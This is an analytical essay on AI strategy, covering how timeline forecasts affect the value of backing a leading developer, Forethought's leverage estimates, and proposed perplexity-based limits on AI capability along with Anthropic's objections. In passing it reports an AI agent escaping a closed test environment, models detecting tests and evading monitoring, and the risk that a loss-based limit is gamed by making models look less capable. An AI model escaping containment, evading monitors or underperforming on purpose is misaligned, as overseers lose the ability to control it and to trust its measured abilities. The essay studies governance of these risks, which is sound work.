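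The median date has little effect on the total. In the original example, the median falls in the five-year scenario. A second forecaster might move 25 points of probability from one year to five, which leaves the median the same but cuts the total from 10% to 3%. A third might instead move 20 points from five years to 15, which pushes the median back by a decade but only lowers the total to 9.5%. Two people who both say "probably in about five years" can therefore have good reason to disagree about backing a leader, so it helps to ask them how much probability they give to an early arrival with a fast takeoff.

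### What a 10% chance is worth

Claim (d) determines how much good a better leader does when the other three claims are true. Write *S* for the total from the table, *D* for the number of percentage points by which a more careful leader lowers the chance of disaster, and *C* for the number of points that extra racing adds to it. Then

net benefit = D × S − C

Suppose supporters could choose which of two developers leads today, and the careful one would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. *D* is then 20 percentage points. If *S* is 10%, the benefit is two points. If the two developers were as similar as Anthropic and OpenAI look on the AI Safety Index, *D* might be only five points and the benefit half a point.

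Now suppose their support also provokes rivals into going faster, which adds one point of risk. That halves the net benefit in the first case and makes the support harmful in the second. A low *S* doesn't reduce this added risk, because rivals will have bought chips and rushed out models in response whether or not the lead lasts. When *S* is 10%, an added risk one-tenth as large as *D* cancels the benefit.

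Losing six months of preparation probably does more harm when 18 months are left than when 15 years are left. But unlike the benefit, the harm doesn't fall to almost nothing.

The formula also leaves out the influence a careful company can have on its rivals' safety practices without leading at the critical moment. In the November essay on pacing, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when a company is in the lead but still works when it is further back. However, he is describing his own company's influence, and those rivals have since weakened some of the commitments they made after Anthropic made its own.

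Cutting the chance of a global disaster by two percentage points would be an extraordinary achievement, but no one person can choose the leader. An engineer who joins a company, or a donor who funds it, changes its prospects very slightly. This reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. But because the effect is so small, each person has to compare it with what else they could do.

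### Which dates to plan for

People often argue that they should plan for AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely, because their work would matter more then. Forethought examined this argument in its January 2026 note on leverage, which it defines as the expected impact of a strategy if AI fully automates AI research by a given date. To choose a strategy, someone would multiply its leverage at each date by the probability of that date.

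The note compares the three scenarios described earlier, in which automation comes by 2027, 2035 or 2045 and the likely front-runners differ. It concludes that investing in today's front-runners is most valuable if automation comes early.

The answer is less obvious for other work. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two sets of rough estimates in the note put the value of that future 30–50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a fast, early takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize control of the world's resources. The estimated value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mostly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

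A person should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because if automation is a year away, there are too few people to hire and too little time to start projects for them to spend tens of billions of dollars well. A later and slower takeoff might give them a long period in which they could pay for as many human-level AI researchers as they liked. Forethought advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, and tentatively recommends still later dates for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover.

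Leverage has to be weighted by the probability of each timeline. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points if automation comes in 2027 and by one point if it comes in 2035, and gives those dates probabilities of 30% and 35%. On the note's first set of estimates, a successful future is worth 1.29 times as much with automation in 2035 as in 2027, so the expected value of the researcher's work is almost the same for both dates (0.30 × 1.5 against 0.35 × 1 × 1.29). On the second set, it is about a fifth higher for 2035. According to the note, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look most valuable with automation in 2027.

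The note is also useful to people who care which country leads but not which company. One set of its estimates gives America a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of beating China to AGI at the three dates. Replacing the company's chances in the first table with these figures raises the total from 10% to 25%, and only 56% of it comes from the earliest date. A preference for a country can therefore hold under much more uncertainty about timelines than a preference for a company.

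Ord agrees that people should prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, and in the March essay for Forethought he strongly recommends this to governments and academics. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He is also less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world, and a plan to keep one company ahead depends heavily on them.

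### Actions that need less of a forecast

Some ways of making AI safer work whoever is in front. The table puts the most demanding action first.

| Action | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Helping one company stay ahead | The critical period comes soon, takeoff is fast, the company still leads, and it behaves better than its rivals |
| Extending America's lead over China | Takeoff is fast enough for the lead to count, America still leads, and it uses the lead well |
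| Rules that bind every frontier developer | Governments can write and enforce them before the critical period |
| Outside audits of every frontier developer | Auditors get enough access, and somebody acts on what they find |
| Publishing measurements of progress | The measurements are honest, and people can interpret them |

The last three don't require anyone to know which company will lead. In November Amodei proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Each would apply to Anthropic now and to whichever company replaced it.

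Embedded evaluators matter most for the other measures, because a speed limit does little if nobody can check that companies obey it. In the September essay, Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

Audits can also improve the forecasts. Several forecasters moved their dates much earlier because of METR's 11-week audit at Anthropic. In the example above, raising the chance of arrival within a year from 30% to 60% nearly doubles the value of having the right leader. Someone unsure whether to back a company could therefore reasonably put effort into audits first, provided they are quick.

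These alternatives depend less on knowing who will lead, but they may take effect too late. A researcher can join a company next month, while a law may take years and wouldn't help if the critical period began before it passed. Audits and published measurements are less exposed to this problem because companies can start them without a law.

Karpf, who objected to Amodei's company setting the pace, would put regulation before the choice of leader. He argues that new technologies tend to go where the money is, and that regulation can change where the money is. On this view, a careful leader under today's incentives may do less good than an ordinary one under better rules. This is plausible for the front-runners, which differ little, but harder to believe for Anthropic and xAI, which differ much more.

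### Limits tied to ability

A rule that takes effect on a fixed date relies on a forecast, even if nobody intended it to. A pause set for 2029 would come too late if a SAR arrives in 2027, and might come a decade too early if progress stalls. A rule that takes effect when models reach a measured level of ability doesn't require predicting when that will happen.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made the case for one possible yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Perplexity is another form of pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Then

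log-perplexity = average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At 80%, the perplexity falls to 1.25. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit on perplexity sets the lowest score a model may have.

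Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He also expects that by then today's auditing methods will work less well and models will detect tests more often. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

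Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their 30 November post on keeping people in control, which proposed two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

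The proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit, name an inspector or set a penalty, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, read OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the post as it stands, though Pachocki's range at least suggests where a first limit could go. OpenAI also says its caution has already set it back. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. It wants shared rules so that companies that pause in this way don't fall behind.

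A trigger of this kind could come into force much sooner than people expect. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the scores OpenAI published for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had set a limit 0.05 below their current score, they would have had more than two years to prepare their safeguards at the old pace, but only about four months at the new one. They would not have needed to rewrite the limit when progress sped up, as they would have if it were set by date.

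The acceleration may be partly measurement error. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it admits is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks basing a limit on loss has three faults.

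A limit based on loss doesn't account for what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, whose losses are about equal but whose scores differ by 22 points, or around nine months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

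OpenAI's own data also support this. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have detected almost no change while companies were inventing reasoning models. Caputo (2025) described an earlier case in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

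The measure is also easy to game. Companies usually want their models to look good on a test, but under this rule they would want them to look bad. Kaplan says a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable.

His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that works against its developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the rule could make AI less safe even if everyone obeyed it.

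Companies are also hard to compare, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a model's loss on a word totals 1.4, the average loss per token is 0.70 when the word has two tokens and 0.47 when it has three. Davidmanheim points out that an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike the unadjusted measure, but this doesn't weaken Kaplan's objections, which rest largely on OpenAI's models.

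These problems don't rule out limits tied to ability. Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss and add three other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all four at once. The last measure would also help developers detect the danger most relevant to takeoff, although Anthropic has admitted that it may notice such an acceleration only afterward.

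Setting a trigger still requires somebody to decide which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Time horizons have the same problem, since researchers can extend the trend but can't agree on what horizon AGI would need. A trigger requires a judgement about the level instead of a forecast of the date, and developers can at least revise that judgement as they test each new model.

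Research can also continue under a limit on finished models. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that better algorithms would accumulate while the limit was in place, and that if China stole them, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use or make them wait before deploying new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon be able to show that resuming is safe.

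A shared limit would make the choice of leader less important while it lasted, because the leading company would reach it first and wait there as the others caught up. When the limit rose, several companies could resume from nearly the same position, with discoveries they had not yet used. Race models suggest that they would then have the most reason to cut corners on safety, so the rules for passing a limit would matter at least as much as where developers set it.
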